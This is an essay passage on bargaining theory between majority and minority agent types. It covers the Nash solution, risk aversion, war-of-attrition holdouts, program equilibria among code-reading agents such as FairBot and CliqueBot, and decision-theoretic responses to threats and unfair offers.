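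Nash also imposed three conditions on the agreement. There must be no alternative that both parties prefer, removing options they would not have chosen must not change the outcome, and both must gain equally in a symmetrical situation. His proof rescales the parties' utilities so that the agreement with the largest product of gains gives each party a gain of 1. No other agreement can then have gains totaling more than 2, because some mix of the two would have a larger product. All the options therefore fit inside a larger symmetrical set in which the fair outcome is a gain of 1 for each party. Removing the extra options does not change that outcome.

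In Nash's example, Bill and Jack barter small possessions such as a book, a ball and a knife. The trade with the largest product of gains gives Bill 12 and Jack 5, for a product of 60. If we multiply all of Jack's numbers by nine, his gain becomes 45 and the product becomes 540, but every other trade's product also grows ninefold, so the same trade still has the largest product.

The solution can also be derived without relying only on these conditions. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) studies two models in which parties take turns making offers. The parties want to settle because they are impatient in one model, and because the talks may collapse in the other. As the pressure to settle becomes negligible, each model's only equilibrium approaches the Nash solution, given the right utilities and breakdown point. *Positive feedback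 in coordination games* (Hwang and Rey-Bellet, 2018) derives the solution in a third way, as the long-run convention in a population whose members usually choose their best response but sometimes make mistakes. If members deviate only towards conventions that would benefit them, the resulting split is more equal.

The shares should cancel in other models too, because multiplying all of an agent's payoffs by a positive constant doesn't change which act is best for it. In Rasmusen's model, for example, each party chooses how tough to be, and extra toughness always adds to the risk of breakdown. The parties end up at an even split because whoever has the bigger share loses more from a breakdown and so has less reason to be tough. If a majority member faces this choice in one round out of ten, its gain from a bigger share and its loss from a breakdown shrink by the same factor, so its best choice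 stays the same.

### When a small gain is a strong position

It is hard to win a small advantage in Bill and Rose's game, because Rose loses twice what Bill gains with each step away from full cooperation. A bargain in which one side gains exactly what the other loses makes a better test. Suppose each encounter divides a pie of 2. Members of the same type take 1 each, and members of different types get nothing if they fail to agree. If a majority member gets x from a cross-type pie, the Nash solution maximises x(2 − x), which gives each side 1 whatever each type's share of the population.

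This seems to conflict with a basic premise of Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (2019), which uses bargaining theory to model an agent torn between moral theories. They note that a party that stands to gain little from agreement is in a stronger position. A majority member stands to gain little from agreement with the minority. Yet they also use the Nash solution, and value it because it needs no common unit for the parties' gains.

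The two claims fit together because a party's gain may be small for different reasons. Suppose Bill would still get 0.6 from an encounter if he and Rose failed to agree. The product is then (x − 0.6)(2 − x), which is largest at x = 1.3. His gain from agreement is smaller but his terms are better, because a breakdown now leaves him with more while the total to be divided is unchanged. A majority member's gain is small only because it rarely meets the minority. When they do meet, a breakdown leaves the majority member with nothing, as it does Rose.

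While the types are in dispute, a majority member gets 0.9 per round from its own type, and a minority member gets 0.1. The majority member would still get its 0.9 after settling with the minority, so this income doesn't affect what it gains by settling. Income during a strike does matter, because a worker who settles gives up strike pay. According to Binmore and colleagues, when parties bargain over a wage during a strike, the breakdown point should be what each receives while the strike lasts.

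Random meeting also does not let a majority member leave Rose and find a better partner in the same round. Even if it did, the chapter's account of outside options suggests that the effect would be limited. An option that a party can take only by leaving the talks changes the split only if it is worth more than the party would get by staying. With a pie of 2, if Bill had an outside offer of 0.6, the split would stay even, but an offer of 1.2 would raise his share to 1.2.

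### Rules that compare gains

The cancellation fails for bargainers who aim at equal gains, because the result depends on whether they compare gains per member or total gains for each type. Per round, a majority member gains 0.1x from a deal and a minority member gains 0.9(2 − x). These are equal at x = 1.8, where both are 0.18. In general, equal gains per member give the majority member 2m of the 2 units divided in each encounter. If the types compare total gains instead, each encounter adds x to one total and 2 − x to the other, so the totals are equal at x = 1.

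A rule of equal gains per head adds 0.18 per round to every member's average. This raises a majority member from 0.9 to 1.08 and a minority member from 0.1 to 0.28, so the gap between them stays the same. Bargainers who wanted equal averages instead would split every pie evenly, and each would average 1.

In Bill and Rose's game, equal gains per head require 0.1(1 + q) = 0.9(1 − 2q), so q is 8/19, or about 0.42. Bill then gets 2.42 and Rose gets 1.16. Rose's concession is close to the largest she has any reason to make, and it results from a rule of equality, without any threat.

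*Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations* (Kalai, 1977) offers a possible reason for agents to follow such a rule. It proves that if the way people bargain meets certain plausible conditions, they must be comparing one person's utility with another's. The Nash solution makes no such comparison. In Nash's barter example, Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, so an equal-gains rule would shift the trade towards Jack. If we multiply Jack's utilities by nine, the gains become 12 and 45, and the same rule would shift the trade towards Bill, although nobody's preferences have changed.

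This sensitivity may also tempt bargainers to choose their units strategically. *Twofold Optimality of the Relative Utilitarian Bargaining Solution* raises this problem for a rule that adds up everyone's utilities, since players can change the result by rescaling the utilities they declare. Agents that read each other's source code can't lie about their utilities as easily. But even if both are honest, an agent that wants paperclips and one that wants staples still have no common unit.

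A common unit does exist sometimes, for example when members of both types want the same caps for the same reasons, or when someone has laid down how to weigh one agent's welfare against another's. *Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives* (2025) argues that if a welfare function comes from outside the bargain, the demand for indifference to scale becomes questionable. Equal gains would then be a reasonable aim. The majority would still need the minority to count per head, and a minority member could reply that in each encounter both sides lose the same from a breakdown, yet x = 1.8 gives one side nine times as much as the other. The per-head rule is a convention that suits the majority, and the majority's size doesn't oblige anyone to adopt it.

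### Why caution costs the minority more

Repeated agents may add up their payoffs, and then the Nash solution itself can favour the majority. Suppose each agent cares about its average payoff over many rounds and values it by its logarithm, so that equal percentage changes matter equally. With an even split, every agent averages 1. A breakdown between the types would leave a majority member with 0.9 and a minority member with 0.1. The Nash solution now maximises

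ln[(0.9 + 0.1x)/0.9] × ln[(0.1 + 0.9(2 − x))/0.1],

and the maximum is at x ≈ 1.35. The majority member takes about 1.35 of each cross-type pie and leaves 0.65. Its average rises from 1 to about 1.04, and the minority member's falls to about 0.68.

On the logarithmic scale, a minority member loses about 22 times as much from a breakdown as a majority member does. A difference in size alone would cancel, as before. The terms change because the logarithm has a different shape over the two members' ranges. It is almost straight between 0.9 and 1.1, where a majority member's average can vary, but bends sharply between 0.1 and 1.9, where a minority member's can. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Thirteen ways to split a cake* notes that changes of unit and starting point don't affect the Nash solution, but non-linear changes in utility do.

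Economists call an agent with such a bent curve risk-averse, meaning that it prefers a sure amount to a gamble with the same average. Risk aversion weakens a bargainer. Suppose the types are at an even split and one side considers holding out for 1.1 instead of 1, at the risk of a lasting breakdown. An agent that valued payoffs in proportion to their size would accept a risk of up to 9.1%. Under the logarithm, a majority member would accept up to 8.6% and a minority member only 3.6%, because the minority member already has most of what the whole pie would be worth to it and would lose almost all of that in a breakdown. The majority can therefore hold out for more. At x ≈ 1.35, both sides would accept the same risk for a slightly bigger slice, so neither has an advantage.

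Alvin Roth showed that when two parties divide a sum of money once, the Nash bargaining solution gives the more risk-averse party less than half. For example, if Bill takes payoffs at face value and Rose values them by their square roots, Bill gets 4/3 of a sum of 2 and Rose gets 2/3. *Divide the Dollar and Conquer More* builds on this result. If the parties divide the money in several stages, with each stage's result as the fallback for the next, the more risk-averse party still gets no more than half.

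In those cases one party is more cautious by nature. In the logarithmic example, everyone has the same attitude to money, and the minority is more cautious only because a breakdown would leave it poorer. Group size affects the bargain through this difference in wealth, which requires agents to carry payoffs from one encounter to the next. A majority member who has only one encounter is as poor as Rose if it breaks down. If all agents had only one encounter and valued payoffs by their square roots, they would split the pie evenly whatever the size of each group.

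The majority's gain depends on how sharply the curve bends. With the square root of the average payoff instead of its logarithm, a member of a 90% majority gets about 1.18. The table gives the majority member's part of a cross-type pie for majorities of other sizes.

| Majority's share | Nash solution, one-shot agents with the same attitude to risk | Nash solution, logarithm of average payoff | Equal gains per head | Equal gains per type |
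|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 70% | 1 | 1.15 | 1.4 | 1 |
| 90% | 1 | 1.35 | 1.8 | 1 |
| 99% | 1 | 1.58 | 1.98 | 1 |

The logarithmic effect is weaker in Bill and Rose's own game. With their original payoffs, the Nash solution remains full cooperation at every majority share, even for agents that value the logarithm of their average. In a 90% population, a breakdown would leave a minority member with an average of 1.1, which is well above zero, and any concession would still waste half of what she gave up. If we subtract one point from every payoff, so that a breakdown yields nothing, the solution moves only to q ≈ 0.05, meaning Bill would keep his cap about one time in twenty. Subtracting a constant from every payoff normally doesn't affect the Nash solution, but here the subtraction comes before the logarithm, so it changes how poor a breakdown makes each agent.

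Risk aversion can also protect a bargainer. *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes* (Roth and Rothblum, 1982) showed that it need not be a disadvantage when the agreement is itself a gamble that may leave a party worse off than breakdown. A concession in the Prisoner's Dilemma is such a gamble, because Rose hands over her cap and may end up with none. If she plays once and takes payoffs at face value, she will accept any q up to 1/2. If she values them by their square roots, she will accept only up to about 0.29. In a single encounter, a majority would therefore have to ask less of a cautious minority. Over many encounters, this protection fades as the good and bad outcomes average out.

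### How long each side can hold out

An agent may also have an absolute limit on what it can lose, such as the size of its reserves. Suppose each agent can bear a total loss of 9. Minority members lose 0.9 per round during a dispute, so they last 10 rounds, while majority members lose 0.1 and last 90. The shares don't cancel here, because a majority member loses less per round but has the same reserve.

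The majority's advantage depends on whether each agent brings its own reserve or each type has a common fund of the same size. If every agent brings a reserve of 9, the majority has 8,100 in total and the minority has 900. Each type loses 90 per round, so the majority lasts 90 rounds and the minority lasts 10. Pooling within a type wouldn't help the minority, since its members all run out together. But if each type had a common fund of 900, both would last 10 rounds.

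It also matters that the limit is on total losses and not on the cost of delay relative to the prize. Binmore and colleagues describe a model in which each party pays a fixed cost for every period without agreement. The party with the lower cost gets the whole surplus, or all but a small part of it if the other party makes the first offer. Costs in this model are measured relative to what each party is bargaining for. A majority member's cost is 0.1 and a minority member's is 0.9, but the majority member's share in the cross-type pies is smaller by the same factor, so the two sides are equally matched. If every agent instead paid the same flat fee per round while the dispute lasted, a majority member would pay nine times as much as a minority member relative to its stake, and the minority would get nearly everything.

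If both sides know that the minority will have to settle after 10 rounds, a minority member may settle at once rather than lose 9 rounds first. But the two sides may not know each other's limits. *Costly Bargaining as a War of Attrition* (Karagözoğlu and Rachmilevitch, 2018) describes a game in which two players must keep paying to stay in, and neither can see whether the other has paid. If only one stops, the other gets the whole pie. When the costs and the players' impatience are small enough, every symmetric equilibrium is a war of attrition, in which each player waits for the other to drop out.

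In a simple model of such a contest, Osborne found that when one party becomes more risk-averse, the other may end up worse off, contrary to what the Nash solution predicts for riskless outcomes. A party may even want to appear more risk-averse than it is. So a minority's risk aversion, which helps the majority under the Nash solution, may not help the majority win a waiting game.

Waiting must also gain the majority more than it loses during the dispute. In Bill and Rose's game, a majority member loses 1 in total over ten rounds of dispute, and the largest possible concession then gives it 0.05 per round, so it needs another 20 rounds to recover the loss. If the two types will share a population for fewer than 30 rounds altogether, a majority member does better to cooperate from the start, even if the minority is certain to give way in the tenth round.

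## Whether a majority's threat works

Suppose Bill threatens to defect unless Rose hands over her cap and lets him keep his own a quarter of the time. Carrying out the threat would leave him worse off than dropping it, so Rose may doubt that he means it. But if she can read his source code, she can see whether he would carry it out. Before they meet, his program already fixes how he will respond to anything she does, so he can't change his mind later.

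### How code makes a threat credible

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) studies games in which each player submits a program instead of choosing an act. A computer runs the programs, and each program can read the text of the others. In one example, two programmers decide whether to open their disk space to the public, with the payoffs of a Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose both submit a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Both then cooperate. If one programmer submits anything else, the other's program defects, and the one who switched gets at most the payoff for mutual defection. Neither therefore gains by switching while the other keeps the same program. Tennenholtz calls a set of programs in which no player can gain this way a program equilibrium.

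Comparing texts is a crude test, since two programs that use it would defect against each other if they were written in different notations. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) uses proof instead. Its program FairBot searches for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. One might expect two FairBots to defect against each other, since each seems to need the other to cooperate first.

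Bill and Rose, both FairBots, cooperate because of Löb's theorem, a result in logic. If a formal system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" for some statement S, it can also prove S. Let S be the statement that Bill and Rose cooperate with each other. If S is provable, each can find a proof that the other cooperates, so both cooperate and S is true. The system can verify this reasoning from their code, so by Löb's theorem it can prove S. Each FairBot then finds the proof and cooperates.

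The two FairBots may have different code and even search for proofs in different formal systems. So agents of different types can cooperate even when their choices are not linked. FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, which Barasz and colleagues consider a waste. Their PrudentBot also requires a proof that the other program would defect against DefectBot, so it defects against programs that always cooperate. Neither FairBot nor PrudentBot ever cooperates with a program that defects against it.

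These programs make no random choices, but if Bill kept his cap at random a quarter of the time, no proof could establish that he would cooperate, so a FairBot in Rose's place would defect. A minority of FairBots would never make a concession, and a majority that knew this would do better to cooperate fully.

Yet agents that can read each other's code can also reward or punish any feature of it, as Barasz and colleagues point out. Their TrollBot, for instance, cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot. They don't expect such an agent to arise naturally. A program that cooperates only with those that concede is less strange, since its owner benefits from the concession. The paper leaves open how proof-based agents would agree on one outcome in games with several good ones.

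### Every acceptable bargain can be an equilibrium

By Tennenholtz's second theorem, any outcome players can reach by choosing their acts independently, whether or not they randomize, is the result of some program equilibrium, as long as each player gets at least a minimum payoff. This minimum is the lowest payoff the others can hold a player to when that player responds as well as possible. In Bill and Rose's game it is 1, because Bill can hold Rose to 1 by defecting, and she can guarantee herself 1 by defecting herself. Game theorists call such results folk theorems, and already had similar ones for repeated games.

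The proof builds the program. Pick the outcome, for example the terms at q = 1/4, where Bill gets 2.25 and Rose 1.5. Both players submit a text with three instructions:

- If the other text differs from this one, defect.
- If the texts match and you are Bill, cooperate with probability 3/4.
- If the texts match and you are Rose, cooperate.

If Rose submits any other program, Bill defects and she gets at most 1 instead of 1.5. If Bill submits any other program, he gets at most 1 instead of 2.25. Neither gains by changing programs, so the concession is an equilibrium. Agents of different types can use the same construction if each program specifies the text it expects from the other side. In games with more players, the text includes a punishment for each player, which the others carry out if that player's program differs.

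With the names swapped, Rose keeps her cap a quarter of the time, Bill always hands his over, and the minority extracts the concession. This is an equilibrium for the same reason. So are full cooperation, mutual defection and every concession by either side up to q = 1/2.

The range is the same whatever each group's share of the population. The shares change how often Rose meets the majority, but not how the terms of an encounter compare with breakdown. A 99% majority therefore can't sustain a larger concession than a 51% majority can, and the minority can sustain an equally large one in return. Among one-shot agents that read code, numbers can only affect which of these equilibria the population reaches.

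*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, by Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, describes Tennenholtz's equilibria, in which programs compare texts, as very brittle. A majority that made threats with such programs would also punish a minority member that had given in but whose code differed from the expected text by one character. The paper studies programs that run the other program and respond to what it does, so two programs that act alike get the same treatment. A majority using these programs would punish only those who refuse.

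### Threats backed by future encounters

Agents that interact repeatedly don't need access to each other's code if they can punish a defection in later encounters. Suppose every agent meets one random partner per round, and after each round the population continues with a fixed probability. The two types have agreed on terms q. (If Bill sometimes keeps his cap, both sides can check the random draw that determines when.) An agent that defects when it should have cooperated gains 1 immediately. From then on, every member of the other type defects against it, while its own type keeps cooperating with it.

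In each later cross-type encounter, a majority member that cheated loses 1 + q and a minority member that cheated loses 1 − 2q. An agent keeps its word if it expects these losses to add up to at least 1. When m is 0.9, a majority member meets the minority in only one round out of ten. Under full cooperation it would lose 1 at each of those meetings, so it must expect at least ten more rounds. The table gives the number of further rounds each side must expect to have reason to keep the terms.

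| Terms | Majority member | Minority member |
|---|---|---|
| Majority concedes at q = 1/4 | 20 | 0.9 |
| Both cooperate | 10 | 1.1 |
| Minority concedes at q = 1/4 | 8 | 2.2 |
| Minority concedes at q = 8/19 | 7 | 7 |

Here numbers do change the set of possible agreements. If everyone expects nine more rounds, a majority member would cheat on full cooperation but not on terms that give it 2.25. With this kind of punishment, the minority then has to concede something to get any cooperation. Terms that give equal gains per head need the shortest expected future to hold, about seven rounds. The majority has leverage because its members lose so little from the minority's punishment that they would cheat without a larger share. This advantage disappears when the expected future is long, because both sides can then sustain full cooperation and a range of concessions in either direction.

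The result also depends on whom the minority punishes. It might hold the whole majority responsible as soon as any member cheats, which makes sense if the members act together. All majority members then cheat in the same round or not at all. On average, each gains 0.1 in that round and loses 0.1 × (1 + q) in every later one. The share, 0.1, multiplies both the gain and the loss, so it cancels. Under full cooperation, one further round is enough to deter either type from cheating.

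To punish individuals, a minority member must recognise the agent that cheated another minority member in an earlier round. To punish a type, it only needs to know which type an agent belongs to and hear that the type has cheated. An organiser who wipes the players' memories, as in the 2011 discussion, rules out both kinds of punishment, so any remaining threat has to be in the code.

Agents may also need to know what the other side has observed. *Unobserved-Offers Bargaining* (Wolitzky 2022) studies a claimant who takes resources and a responder who sees the claim only imperfectly before accepting or contesting it. In repeated play, the responder can deter aggressive claims if the claimant also sees the responder's signal, but deterrence may be impossible if only the responder sees it. Rose would have a related problem if only Bill could see the draw that decides when he keeps his cap, because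 she could not tell an agreed defection from an extra one.

Reputation affects both sides of a threat. According to *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an agent that carries out a threat makes its later threats more credible, while a victim that gives in invites others to extort it too. The page guesses that a reputation for making threats harms the threatener in most cases. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Economists* treats reputation as a way of making one's algorithm public. On that view, a minority member known to refuse unfair terms is in much the same position as one whose code everyone can read.

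### Defecting to force conversion

A majority may also use a threat to change which decision theory the minority uses. In Dai's puzzle, a single unidentified CDT agent among ninety-nine LDT agents gets 297 points, while the LDT agents get 196 each. In online debates about TDT, someone asked what would happen if the TDT agents defected unconditionally whenever a player entered a CDT agent, to give players a reason to enter a TDT agent instead.

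A player who foresees this policy gets 99 by entering a CDT agent, since everyone defects, and 198 by entering an LDT agent, since everyone cooperates. So a player who is free to choose will enter an LDT agent. But the threat gains the LDT agents very little. Each gets 196 without the threat, 198 if it works, and 99 if it fails and they carry it out. If the threat works with probability c, each expects 198c + 99(1 − c), which is more than 196 only if c is above 97/99, or about 98%.

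The main objection to the proposal was that whatever produced the CDT agent, which might be evolution or chance, may not respond to incentives. The objector imagined two parallel universes full of TDT agents. In one, a child called Alice is born with TDT like everyone else. In the other, a random mutation gives a child called Bob CDT. Both look exactly like their neighbours and play many Prisoner's Dilemmas with them, and Bob seems likely to have the happier life. The threat could not have prevented Bob from having CDT, because nobody chose his decision theory.

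The conversion threat wouldn't keep the number of Bobs small. If Bob's neighbours carry it out, everybody gets 1 per encounter, including Bob. Natural selection within a population favours those who do better than their neighbours, and Bob's neighbours have only lowered their own payoff to match his.

If the LDT agents can recognise CDT agents, they don't need a threat. They defect against CDT agents anyway, which already gives a player who can choose her decision theory enough reason to convert. But a majority that wants concessions from another LDT type can't get a larger share from converts. If Rose could adopt the majority's procedure, its members would cooperate with her fully and she would get 2.

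### Refusing just often enough

Rose doesn't have to reward Bill's threat, even if she believes it. In 2013, Yudkowsky's *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* proposed a way to respond. His example is a Prisoner's Dilemma over four rounds, in which mutual cooperation throughout gives each agent 12 and mutual defection throughout gives each 8. One agent offers to cooperate in three rounds and defect in one if the other cooperates in all four. The first agent would then get 14 and the second 9.

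An agent that accepts 9 because it is more than 8 will get the same offer from everyone who reads its code. But an agent that refuses every unequal bargain will lose deals with agents that honestly disagree about what is fair. Yudkowsky therefore allows some unequal bargains. If the other agent thinks that 11 for you and 13 for itself would be fair, you can agree to 10 for you and 11 for it. The other agent then gets more than 8 but less than the 12 it would have had under your idea of fairness. The general rule is to take less than your fair share only if the other side also gets less than its fair share.

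*Ultimatum Game*, a page on logical decision theory, expresses this idea in probabilities. A proposer offers a division of ten dollars, and if the responder refuses, both get nothing. A responder that considers 5 fair should always accept 5. If it also accepted every lower offer, it would only get low offers, but if it refused them all, it would get nothing from a proposer who thought 4.99 was fair. So it accepts an offer of 4 with a probability slightly less than 5/6. At 83%, the proposer expects 6 × 0.83 = 4.98, a little less than the 5 from an equal split, and the responder expects 3.32. *Probabilistic Negotiation* gives the same rule for a split of 6 to 4. In general, the responder accepts any offer y below 5 with a probability slightly less than 5/(10 − y).

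Rose can do the same with Bill, although her refusal leaves him with 1 rather than nothing. If he demands q and she accepts with probability p, he expects p(2 + q) + (1 − p) = 1 + p(1 + q). This is less than 2 when p is less than 1/(1 + q). If he demands q = 1/4, she should accept slightly less than 80% of the time. Bill then expects slightly less than 2, and she expects about 1.4.

The rule removes the incentive to demand more at every population share. If demanding more gives Bill less than 2 in one cross-type encounter, it also lowers his average over a thousand rounds, however few of those rounds pair him with the minority.

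But when the majority persists anyway, the minority loses much more than the majority does. Suppose each encounter divides a pie of 10, members of the same type take 5 each, and members of a 90% majority always offer the minority 4. The average payoffs per round depend on how often the minority accepts.

| Minority's response | Majority member | Minority member |
|---|---|---|
| No unfair offers | 5 | 5 |
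| Accepts always | 5.1 | 4.1 |
| Accepts 83% of the time | 4.998 | 3.49 |
| Accepts half the time | 4.8 | 2.3 |
| Never accepts | 4.5 | 0.5 |

At 83%, when the majority makes unfair offers, each of its members loses 0.002 per round and each minority member loses about 1.5. A minority member would do better by giving in. Its refusals are worth making only if they change what the majority offers, and a loss of 0.002 gives the majority little reason to change. The minority can increase the penalty, but it bears most of the resulting loss. A majority that works out its policy in advance will see that unfair offers lower its own payoff. One that is mistaken about the minority's policy, or sincerely believes that 4 is fair, can keep making them and lose almost nothing.

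The minority must also act together. *Ultimatum Game* considers responders who accept an offer of 3 with a probability of 70%, which gives the proposer 4.90 on average, slightly less than it would get from a fair offer. If some responders are "doves" that accept the same offer 90% of the time, the proposer averages 6.30 from them. When more than one responder in fourteen is a dove and the proposer can't tell which, it gets more by offering 3 to everyone than by making fair offers. The others then have to refuse more often to protect themselves. Many people already refuse low offers more often than the rule requires. In experimental results quoted on the page, 79% accepted 4 and 45% accepted 3, so a proposer could expect only 3.15 from the lower offer. If the majority can read code, it can make low offers only to the doves, so they don't endanger the rest of the minority in this way.

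Second offers are another weak point. A commenter on *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* (Samin, 2024), which defends the rule, asked about a proposer that opens with a tiny offer and improves it after each refusal. If the responder judges each offer separately, it will probably accept a bad one. Refusing any later offer that is less than fair does not solve this, because a proposer could ask for a 9 to 1 split in its favor, succeed half the time and settle for 5 to 5 otherwise. It would then get 7 on average and leave the responder with 3. Samin's answer is to refuse every opening offer from such an agent, explain the policy, and use the probabilities only for its last offer. The commenter worried that this would also block honest offers prompted by new information.

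The rule may have to waste some value to resist exploitation. According to *Ultimatum Game*, Stuart Armstrong had proved that no bargaining solution can always be on the Pareto frontier and also give agents no reason to lie about what they want. In reply to Yudkowsky, Armstrong suggested giving each side what the other considers fair for it. If Bill thinks the terms at q = 1/4 are fair and Rose favours full cooperation, he would get 2 and she would get 1.5. Bill then neither gains nor loses by asking for more, and a commenter objected that this would let either side harm the other at no loss to itself. Yudkowsky's small penalty gives Bill a reason not to ask for more.

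*Cooperative Oracles*, a later attempt to formalise the 2013 idea, gives each player a "fair set" of outcomes in which it doesn't consider itself exploited. It takes these sets as given, just as Yudkowsky takes his notion of a fair outcome as given. Two types of agent that start with different ideas of fairness can therefore both follow the rule and still lose some of the value they could have shared in every dispute.

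### Why a majority might still demand more

A majority has no reason to challenge this policy if it knows the policy and responds to it. In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni (2023) argues that neither condition is guaranteed. His argument is about advanced AI systems that bargain over high stakes, but it applies to any agents that can commit in advance.

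To make a hawkish demand is to insist on more than a fair share and refuse to settle for less. If Bill insists on q = 1/4, he risks 1 to gain 0.25, so the demand is worth making only if he thinks Rose will give way more than 80% of the time. Under her rule, Rose gives way slightly less often than that, so Bill has no reason to make the demand if he knows the rule. If he must commit before he learns it, he can only guess how often she will give way.

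Bill may prefer to commit before he learns anything, because if he waits to see Rose's demand, he can only adapt to it and loses the chance to make her adapt to his. Rose can reason the same way. Each then hurries to make a commitment that doesn't depend on the other's. This is known as a commitment race. If both insist on a concession of a quarter, they end up with 1 each.

DiGiovanni considers the proposal that agents commit to fair demands and refuse unfair ones in proportion to their unfairness. He thinks this would prevent nearly all conflict only if one of two assumptions holds. Either almost all capable agents reason so similarly that when one chooses the fair policy, the others do too, or an agent's counterpart will choose the best response to that agent's policy.

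He finds the first assumption implausible even among agents with the same decision theory. They may model the problem differently, attend to different evidence about each other or take different shortcuts in their calculations. Experience may also lead them to bargain differently, since the best way to bargain depends on whom one has been bargaining with. As for the second assumption, an agent that adopts the fair policy avoids adjusting to the other side's demands so as not to be exploited. It can't be confident that the other side will be more accommodating than it is.

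He argues that it doesn't help either if both agents are updateless. An updateless agent can disregard information that would weaken its position, such as that the other side has already made a demand. But if both do this, they are playing Chicken again, each acting on its prior guess about the other, and their guesses may not match. Being updateless does protect an agent from foolish commitments, such as those it would make only because it hadn't thought of a fairer solution.

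DiGiovanni doesn't expect hawkish demands to be the norm, because more agents will accept fair terms, but he claims that some agents with unusual values or beliefs may find the gamble worthwhile. A commenter replied that an agent might see from another's code that the other will refuse a high demand, or might conclude that most agents accept only roughly fair terms. DiGiovanni answered that the first argument applies equally to an agent that commits to a high demand and expects others to read its code and adapt. He added that insisting on fairness with everyone is risky if some agents may already have committed to high demands.

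The debate over Samin's defence reached much the same point. Samin thinks an LDT agent should treat a stone with "Threat" written on it like any other threatener, so that fewer people throw stones at the agent. A reader pointed out that one would surely swerve to avoid a rolling boulder. If so, agents have an incentive to make themselves look like boulders. Samin replied that an LDT agent swerves for a boulder that rolls downhill by itself, but not for an agent that has turned itself into a boulder because it expected others to swerve. *Ultimatum Game* has a similar rule for a robot built to refuse anything less than 9 out of 10. The other player should offer it 9 at most 55% of the time, so that nobody profits from building such a robot. The same reader asked whether anyone could derive these results from a formal version of LDT, and another recalled hearing Yudkowsky call this an open problem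 about a year earlier.

This distinction helps only if the threatener expects the victim to apply it. Another commenter on Samin's post observed that the threatener and the victim both start with the choice of whether to make their strategy depend on the other's. Cooperation among victims, for example, may break this symmetry in their favour, but other things may favour threateners.

A majority's size doesn't by itself give its members an advantage. The 80% figure comes from what Bill stands to gain and lose in a single encounter, and it is the same for Rose if she demands a quarter from him. But numbers could still matter if agents expect them to. If everyone believes that minorities give way, Bill will commit to his demand, and Rose, expecting that he has, will give way because she prefers 1.5 to 1. That belief is self-fulfilling, but so is the opposite belief, that majorities give way.

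### Bargaining that leaves less room for threats

Several proposals are meant to limit the damage when demands clash. In Yudkowsky's version, each side lists offers, starting with the outcome it considers fair. Each later offer is worse for the side making it and slightly worse for the other side, for example 100 each, then 98 and 99, then 96 and 98. The two sides work down their lists until they meet. Neither gains by starting from a more selfish idea of fairness, and they usually avoid the worst outcome.

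DiGiovanni objects that an agent may do better by staying out of the procedure. He imagines a "Clippy" that is confident a "Friendly" opponent will back down from a serious conflict. If Clippy agrees to the procedure, Friendly will know that the worst conflict has been ruled out and may demand more. Clippy therefore declines. Friendly could promise not to raise its demand, but it would have to prove how it would have behaved if Clippy had stayed out, which is harder than proving what its code does now.

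A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how agents bargain that leaves none of them worse off than their original approach would have, whatever demands they make. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* proposes one for agents that can read each other's code, and aims to give each agent its own reason to adopt it. The change is meant to make failed bargaining less harmful, so it wouldn't necessarily stop a majority from asking for too much.

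*Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions* is part of a series of posts about finding a better way to choose the terms themselves. One candidate is the CoCo value, which applies when players can pay each other. The players choose the acts with the largest total payoff, then divide that total according to how they would fare in a contest where each tried to maximise its own payoff minus the other's. Bill and Rose's game is symmetrical, so they would tie in this contest and each get 2, regardless of the population shares. But the CoCo value rewards an agent for acquiring new ways to hurt the other.

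A later solution in the same series corrects this for unconditional threats, so giving players the power to destroy one another's payoffs doesn't change its outcome. Conditional threats remain a problem, partly because they are hard to tell apart from conditional rewards. Compared with full cooperation, for example, Bill's demand is a threat to defect unless Rose accepts less, but compared with breakdown, it is an offer to cooperate three times in four if she hands over her cap.

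## Cooperating only with one's own kind

A type can also refuse to cooperate with outsiders without making any threat. A CliqueBot is a program that, like Tennenholtz's, cooperates only with copies of itself. Rose cannot change how it treats her by offering a concession. A CliqueBot still benefits from being in a larger clique, because it meets more partners that cooperate with it.

### Two rival cliques

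Suppose two types of CliqueBot, A and B, play Bill and Rose's game with random partners, and a fraction a of the population is type A. An A member gets 2 when paired with its own type and 1 when paired with the other, so it averages 2a + (1 − a) = 1 + a. A B member averages 2(1 − a) + a = 2 − a. The averages are equal when a is 1/2, and A does better when a is larger. If 90% of the population is type A, A members average 1.9 and B members average 1.1.

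If each agent plays once per generation and leaves one copy of itself for each point it scores, the type that starts with more than half the population takes over. If A starts with 60%, it passes 90% after seven generations and 99% after eleven.

The population shares cancelled out when one-shot agents bargained under the Nash solution, but they don't here, because selection compares members of one type with members of the other. The unequal loss per member from exclusion accounts for the whole difference between 1.9 and 1.1.

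The threshold is one half only because both types gain equally from cooperating among themselves. If A members gain g from each other's cooperation and B members gain h, A's share grows when ag is greater than (1 − a)h. So if B's internal cooperation is worth half as much as A's, A needs just over a third of the population. If there are more than two types and all gain equally from internal cooperation, each member's average payoff is 1 plus its type's share of the population, so the largest type takes over even if it starts with only 40%.

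Orthonormal's 2011 puzzle begins with the claim that TDT does very well in two-player games between agents that can read each other's code. According to the puzzle, TDT would drive out both DefectBot and CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, and would beat or tie any other decision theory. A footnote qualifies the last claim, because some decision theories will very probably crush TDT if they start as the majority and be crushed by it if they start as the minority. CliqueBots fit this description. They defect against TDT agents, which defect in return, and each type cooperates with its own kind, so the averages are again 1 + a and 2 − a.

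A commenter used two rival cliques, copies of program A and copies of program B, to prove that no strategy wins against every field of opponents. In a population that is almost entirely A, a newcomer that isn't a copy of A gets at most 1 from nearly everyone it meets, while the residents get 2 from each other. The same is true in a population of B. No program can be a copy of both, so every program fails in at least one of the two populations. A minority therefore can't protect itself against every majority by choosing a better decision theory.

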